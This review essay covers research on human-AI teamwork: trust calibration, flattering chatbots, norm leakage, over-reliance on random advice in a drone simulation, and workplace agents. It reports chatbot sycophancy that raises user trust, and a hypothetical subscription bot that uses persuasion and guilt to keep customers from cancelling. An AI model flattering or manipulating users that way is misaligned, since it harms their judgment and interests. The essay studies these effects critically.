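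Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train chatbots to please users therefore have a reason to keep them flattering. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment in the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. According to the technology news site The Decoder, neither a neutral tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect.

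The experiments asked people immediately afterwards what they were willing to do, but did not check whether they later apologised. They also compared two kinds of chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from the other chatbot making them more willing. If the second effect is large, a frank chatbot could help people make up.

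### Could these effects become lasting habits?

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues propose that habits learned with chatbots could carry over to people, a hypothesis they call norm leakage. People learn that a chatbot responds just as well to a blunt command as to a polite request, and that they never have to apologise to it or return a favour. With enough practice, they may start to communicate with people in the same way. Flattery from chatbots could make this worse by rewarding bluntness and making ordinary disagreement from people feel frustrating. Habits would then pass from interactions with machines to interactions with people, the reverse of what the Computers Are Social Actors theory describes.

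The evidence that Gu and colleagues cite consists mainly of short experiments. In one, by Tey and colleagues, 1,261 participants worked with GPT-4, which the researchers introduced either as an AI or as a human called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI wrote more demanding messages and then judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would have judged more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57 per cent of the time.

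Other experiments suggest different kinds of spillover. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly became less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer. Harrell and Traeger point out that no participants in that research met a fair AI, so any dealings with an AI might have had the same effect. Kim and McGill found that when artificial agents showed social and emotional abilities, people saw actual humans as less human and were more tolerant of humans being mistreated. Making a bot seem more human so that people treat it better could therefore worsen how people see each other.

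One of Harrell and Traeger's results doesn't fit the idea that compliant machines make people treat others worse. People exploited the bot that always cooperated. But those whose first partner had always cooperated, whether labelled human or bot, started out more cooperative with the next person than those whose first partner had chosen at random. This is only weak evidence against norm leakage, because cooperating in a game is very different from obeying commands.

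Evidence on longer use is scarce. In a four-week study, people who used a chatbot more also socialised less with other people. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the size and duration of the effects outside the laboratory are unknown. They also note that some people may practise patience with a chatbot, and that messaging apps had already encouraged short, direct messages.

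A new social norm would require more than lasting individual habits. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* points out that people must also share expectations and reinforce them in each other. To test the prediction, researchers would need to follow people for months or years and compare how they speak to chatbots with how they treat the people around them. Randomly assigning some of them to more accommodating chatbots would also help.

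### Paying to punish people who use AI

Some people will give up their own money to make someone who used AI earn less. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first paid people to count emojis in five pictures. Some of these workers could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Everyone whose pay could later be reduced had solved all five tasks and earned a £1 bonus.

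A second group of 491 people in the UK then received 40 pence each. They could keep the money or spend some of it to destroy part of a worker's bonus, with no gain to themselves. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence. Each person made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one chosen at random. The workers' use of the model was either visible or self-reported.

| Tasks for which the worker used the model | Bonus destroyed, visible use | Bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
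|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI. They destroyed about 26 percentage points more when a worker had used the model for every task. Participants paid only about 7 pence on average to express their disapproval.

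Workers who said they had not used the model lost slightly more than workers who participants could see had not used it. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that participants doubted these denials. But the difference is under two percentage points, and workers who denied using the model did not lose significantly more than those who had no access to it.

The hostility may be mostly a reaction to perceived laziness rather than to AI itself. Participants destroyed more of a worker's bonus when they thought the worker was lazy, and effort is almost all a worker contributes when counting emojis. Niszczota and Grützner did not test whether people would punish someone equally for getting the answers from a friend. Participants also saw every level of use in turn, which may have encouraged them to punish heavier use more. The accountant's colleagues might react differently if the agent helped her finish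 work that they all needed.

Neither an interest in technology nor knowledge of language models made people more lenient. But among people who regularly used such models themselves, punishment rose less steeply as the worker's use increased. The hostility could therefore decline as more people use AI at work, unless regular users were more tolerant before they started.

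## What do the findings imply for designing human-AI teams?

A partner in an economic game only has to be willing to cooperate, but a partner at work also has to be able to do the job. An agent might keep every promise it makes to an accountant and still enter the wrong figures in her ledger. A design that makes people trust a bot more is therefore an improvement only if they trusted it too little before. The aim is calibrated trust, which means people rely on a bot only for the work it does well.

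The games are a better guide to what people will do for a bot, such as sorting its receipts or keeping an agreement with it. A team needs both, and a feature that helps with one may not help with the other.

### What too much and too little reliance cost

Suppose the accountant has 100 invoices to enter, and 20 of them are bad scans.

| Invoices | Agent gets right | Accountant gets right |
|---|---|---|
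| 80 clean scans | 76 | 72 |
| 20 bad scans | 8 | 16 |
| All 100 | 84 | 88 |

If she accepts everything the agent enters, 84 invoices will be right. This is over-reliance, because she would have done better on the bad scans herself. If she ignores the agent, 88 will be right. This is under-reliance, because the agent is more accurate than she is on the clean scans. If she leaves the clean scans to the agent and does the bad ones herself, 92 will be right.

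She needs to know which invoices the agent gets wrong, not just how reliable it is on average. If she accepts 84 of its entries at random because it is right 84 per cent of the time, and does the other 16 invoices herself, she will get about 85 right.

The stakes matter too. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, k the cost of a check and L the cost of an error that nobody notices. If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when

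(1 − p) × L > k, or 1 − p > k/L.

If a check takes six minutes and an unnoticed error takes an hour to fix, she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 10 per cent. She should therefore check the bad scans, where the agent is wrong 60 per cent of the time, but not the clean ones, where it is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If an error would take ten hours to fix, the threshold falls to 1 per cent and she should check everything, even though the agent is just as reliable.

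She can learn these error rates only by giving the agent some work. Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, argue that people sometimes have to trust a partner more than the evidence justifies to start cooperating or to recover after a breakdown. In their experiment, 44 people repeatedly invested in three programmed partners. When the partners became less generous, participants invested less in those they had trusted and tried the ones they had neglected. Because the partners followed a fixed plan, the experiment shows that people explore in this way but does not show that they benefit from it. At work, the safest way to explore is to start the agent on jobs where mistakes are easy to undo.

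### Do people work better with AI than without it?

People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but not as well as the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever had scored higher. If performance followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen combination would beat a person alone about 65 per cent of the time, and the better of the two about 40 per cent of the time.

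*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Its corresponding figures were 0.64 and −0.23, so generative AI has not solved the problem. The comparison is strict, though, because picking the higher score in each experiment favours lucky scores, and a manager doesn't know in advance whether the human or the AI will do better.

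Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as in the invoice example. People also gained more from AI that explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas for further experiments, because the studies also differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

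*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment from October 2024 in which 2,234 people spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank. Each worked with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o that could write text, edit it and choose pictures. People with the agent submitted 50 per cent more ads each, though pairs of people still produced more in total. Raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. Their ads were also more alike. When the researchers ran about 2,000 ads from both kinds of team on X, they found no overall difference in clicks, cost per click or viewing time. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added.

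People with the agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer edits, so they spent more of their time directing and less of it writing. In these teams, people who wrote more about the task tended to make more and better ads, while those who wrote more social messages tended to make fewer and worse ones. In pairs of people, social messages were associated with higher output. Ju and Aral did not assign anyone a way of talking, so people who are good at directing an AI may just be better at making ads. Still, the result does not support designing agents for people to chat with as they would with a colleague.

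For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a one-day workshop in 2024 with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants worked on real product problems, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Expert judges evaluated the solutions without knowing how each had been produced.

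| Who worked on the problem | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. When AI was available, adding a second person raised the average almost not at all. But about 15 per cent of the solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8 per cent from individuals with AI. This difference was of borderline statistical significance.

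In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half of the time, but people with AI did so only about 37 per cent of the time. Their final solutions were still better, because all five of their ideas were better. People with AI were also less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top tenth. AI improved the work but seems to have made people worse at judging it. A team could use AI to produce options and then choose among them without it, though the researchers did not test this.

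Both experiments were over within a day. A longer study, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), placed an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in the group chats of 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. The agent joined in without being asked, questioning quick agreement in nine teams and drawing in quieter members in the other eight. Students' ratings of its helpfulness depended on what it did in each session, not on how much they had trusted AI beforehand, which is an encouraging sign that people can calibrate their trust to an agent's behaviour.

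Students rated the agent that drew people in as less helpful in every session. Its teams also reported working together less well than the others at first, but better by the end. A one-session test would have missed this change. The evidence is tentative because there were few teams, students rated their own teamwork, and the researchers revised the agent after the first session and left out a later session because of a technical fault.

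In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a technology company used over five months. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings and step into a chat uninvited. In interviews, 17 employees described how it disrupted work by missing their teams' unwritten rules. They wanted it to earn its independence gradually instead of starting with all its powers. Interviews can't show whether this would improve the work, but a gradual approach would give people a chance to learn what the agent does badly before it can do much damage.

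### Telling good advice from bad

A bot's voice can help people a great deal in judging its advice if it sounds unsure at the right moments, but making the bot look human does little to help. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, had 93 students identify ships through a simulated periscope. An automated aid gave spoken advice on each ship and was right half the time. It appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice was flat, rose and fell at random, or rose whenever the aid was unsure.

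Carter and colleagues measured calibration with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of correct advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. Someone who accepts the same share of both has a d′ of zero, however trusting they are.

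Average d′ was 2.1 with the flat voice, 2.2 with the random one and 4.5 with the informative one. The picture made no detectable difference. Students rated the random voice as more human than the flat one, but it didn't help them, so the informative voice's benefit came from the information and not from sounding human.

The informative voice had an advantage that real systems lack, because it rose every time the aid was wrong and never when it was right. Students had also practised interpreting it. All students, whichever voice they heard, had learned beforehand that the aid worked well in clear weather, poorly in haze and even worse in fog. Based on the published error rates, a student who accepted the aid's advice in clear weather, rejected it in fog and guessed in haze would have had a d′ of about 1.9. That is close to what students scored without the informative voice, so this briefing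 may explain much of the students' performance. A written confidence score might have worked as well as the voice, but the researchers did not test one.

People will also follow worthless advice if they can't tell it's worthless. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 558 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

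When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy in these cases fell to 54 and 41 per cent, compared with 72 and 65 per cent for initial answers overall. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

Participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was random, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. A robot as accurate as the participants in the first experiment, making independent mistakes, would have agreed with them about 60 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). The random robot agreed 50 per cent of the time, a difference of about one agreement over 12 rounds. But when two equally good judges disagree, each is right half of the time, so changing one's answer in more than half of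 disagreements makes sense only if the robot is the better judge. Participants had no evidence that it was, yet in the second experiment they rated it as more capable than themselves.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request, which reduced over-reliance in an earlier study of meal planning. But their own participants had already chosen an answer before the robot advised them, and they still deferred to it. Feedback on the robot's record might have helped more, since students in the periscope experiment learned after every ship whether they had been right. Holbrook's participants were students and online volunteers in a simple simulation, so the percentages can't be applied to soldiers.

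### Should a bot stand up for itself?

The games suggest that a bot shouldn't cooperate regardless of how people treat it. Students in Wang and colleagues' experiment broke most of their agreements with the persona that always kept its word, and programs that return cooperation but punish defection have done well for decades. This is good evidence about games, but none of the team experiments compared an agent that reciprocates with one that always complies.

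Retaliation would also do more harm at work. If the agent refuses to reconcile the accountant's ledger because she ignored its receipts, her suppliers may get paid late, and the team can no longer count on the agent. It would be better if people benefited immediately from helping the agent. If sorting the receipts takes her five minutes and lets the agent finish a report that saves her twenty, she has a reason to help without anyone punishing her.

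Some evidence from teams supports designing agents to disagree with people, which is different from retaliating against them. Students found an agent that questioned their consensus more helpful than one that encouraged people to participate. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that AI's tendency to agree with people is one reason their participants chose ideas less well. But disagreement takes time and causes some friction, and the teams whose agent questioned them reported worse teamwork than the others by the end. A designer might have the agent object only when a decision is hard to reverse.

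### What to tell people before they start

People cooperated far more with GPT-5.2 after a single chat, probably because the chat told them how the model would play. The equivalent at work is a short exchange about what the agent will do, which cases it gets wrong and when it will ask for help. But the players had a financial reason to cooperate anyway, so the effect may not carry over to work. The best evidence on calibrating trust comes from the periscope experiment, where the briefing named the conditions in which the aid failed. The drone experiments suggest that a general warning such as "This system can make mistakes" is much less useful.

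The exchange takes a few minutes, but the description has to stay accurate, and an update to the agent can suddenly make it wrong. Nixon and colleagues recommend recording every change to an agent's instructions, because people's opinions of it change with its behaviour. Ju and Aral's results suggest keeping the conversation on the task.

The agent could also say who benefits from its work. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are more generous to a machine when they know that a person receives its earnings. The evidence is fairly strong for sharing money with strangers but weaker for offices, where people may already know whom an agent works for. But it takes almost no effort for the agent to write that the receipts belong to the travel department, whose staff will otherwise sort them by hand on Friday.

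Such a message has to be true, and it can misfire if people dislike the beneficiary. It also works partly through guilt, so a bot that mentions a struggling colleague in every request would pressure people, and they might learn to ignore it.

### Who answers for the mistakes?

The accountant checks the agent's work because she answers for the ledger. Suppose instead that an unnoticed error wastes an hour of the company's time but only eight minutes of hers. A six-minute check then saves her time on average only if the chance of an error is above 75 per cent, so she will accept the agent's work unchecked even when the scan is bad. The opposite mistake is to blame her so severely for any error that she redoes everything and the agent saves no time.

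Pay can have the same effect. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment that Alibaba ran with 647 customer service workers in August 2024. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent while it answered customers. Pay depended on both volume and quality for chats that the agent could not handle, but only on volume for chats that it could. These terms give a supervisor more reason to approve an answer quickly than to read it carefully, although professional pride may still make her read it.

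Rules can also push people to defer to the machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* points out that a machine's output can gain authority from an organisation's procedures, even if the machine does not understand its role. If the accountant has to write a justification when she overrules the agent but not when she accepts its figures, accepting them is easier. Asking her for a brief reason in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances would remove that bias with little extra work.

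The case for making one named person responsible for each piece of work is based more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments with human-AI teams. The public goods experiment with rewards and punishments supports it only indirectly, because it changed how people treated one another in a game, not how carefully they checked a machine. The rule is also unfair unless the person responsible has the time and information to check the work.

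### Faces, names and ranks

Human likeness has small and inconsistent effects on trust when something is at stake. In the largest experiment, people entrusted the same amount to a human-like chatbot as to a machine-like one. In the second drone experiment, participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 68 per cent of disagreements, compared with 65 per cent for a plain machine that answered in a text box. The difference is small, but all of the extra trust was misplaced. Participants gave way to an equally talkative machine with no human features in 69 per cent of disagreements, so conversation seems to have mattered more than the body.

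A human face may still make people kinder to a bot, as Oudah and colleagues found for sharing money. That could help a delivery robot that needs passers-by to free it from a snowdrift. But if an agent gives advice, a human face risks raising people's trust in it without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

Designers can also give an agent a job title that signals its rank. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, had 31 people guide aircraft with advice from agents whose rank was shown by one, two or three stars. The participants had two stars. They accepted about 21 per cent of recommendations overall. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high for one-star agents as for three-star ones, and about a third lower for machine-like agents than for human-like ones. Participants also blamed high-ranking human-like agents for failures more than they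 blamed low-ranking human-like ones.

This is weak evidence. When the researchers asked whether each agent had been a leader or a follower, the stars made no difference to participants' answers, so participants may not have registered the ranks. The human-like agents also spoke a greeting, while the others stayed silent. The analysis appears to treat more than 8,000 decisions by 31 people as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.

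The word "teammate" doesn't reliably show how people will judge an agent either. Nixon and colleagues found that students more often used the word for the agent that drew people in, although they thought that agent less helpful. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, employees each worked out for themselves what their agent was and how to treat it. They would learn more from a label such as "enters invoices, cannot approve payments" than from a rank or a first name, though nobody in these studies tried such a label.

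### Cooperation for whose benefit?

A company can use anything that makes people cooperate more with its bot against their interests. For example, a subscription service could try to stop customers from cancelling by having its bot open with friendly chat, make a promise and name an employee who stands to lose a bonus if they leave. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. People may cooperate with such a bot because it is persuasive rather than because its request has merit.

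Cooperation leaves both players better off in a prisoner's dilemma because the game is designed that way, and both players can see the payoffs. The same may hold for the accountant and her agent, because both are supposed to keep the same books in order. It is less likely to hold when the agent negotiates her pay, schedules her holidays or sells her something. In those cases she could cooperate and end up worse off, for example by keeping a subscription she doesn't want.

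Calibration offers a partial test of whether a design helps users. Suppose that people accept 84 per cent of a bot's correct advice and 16 per cent of its wrong advice, that half of the advice is right, and that a warmer design raises these acceptance rates to 95 and 37 per cent. Overall acceptance rises from 50 to 66 per cent, which a company might report as higher trust. But people are no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ is still about 2), and they now act on more than twice as much of the bad. A company that wants to show that a design helps its users should report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice separately.

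This test works only where someone can find out which advice was right. When a bot asks for a donation or a favour, people need to know who gains and to be able to refuse without losing the service. The teams that Qadri and colleagues studied had some control of this kind. They could tag a message so that the agent would not read it, choose whom it could contact privately, and remove it from a chat.
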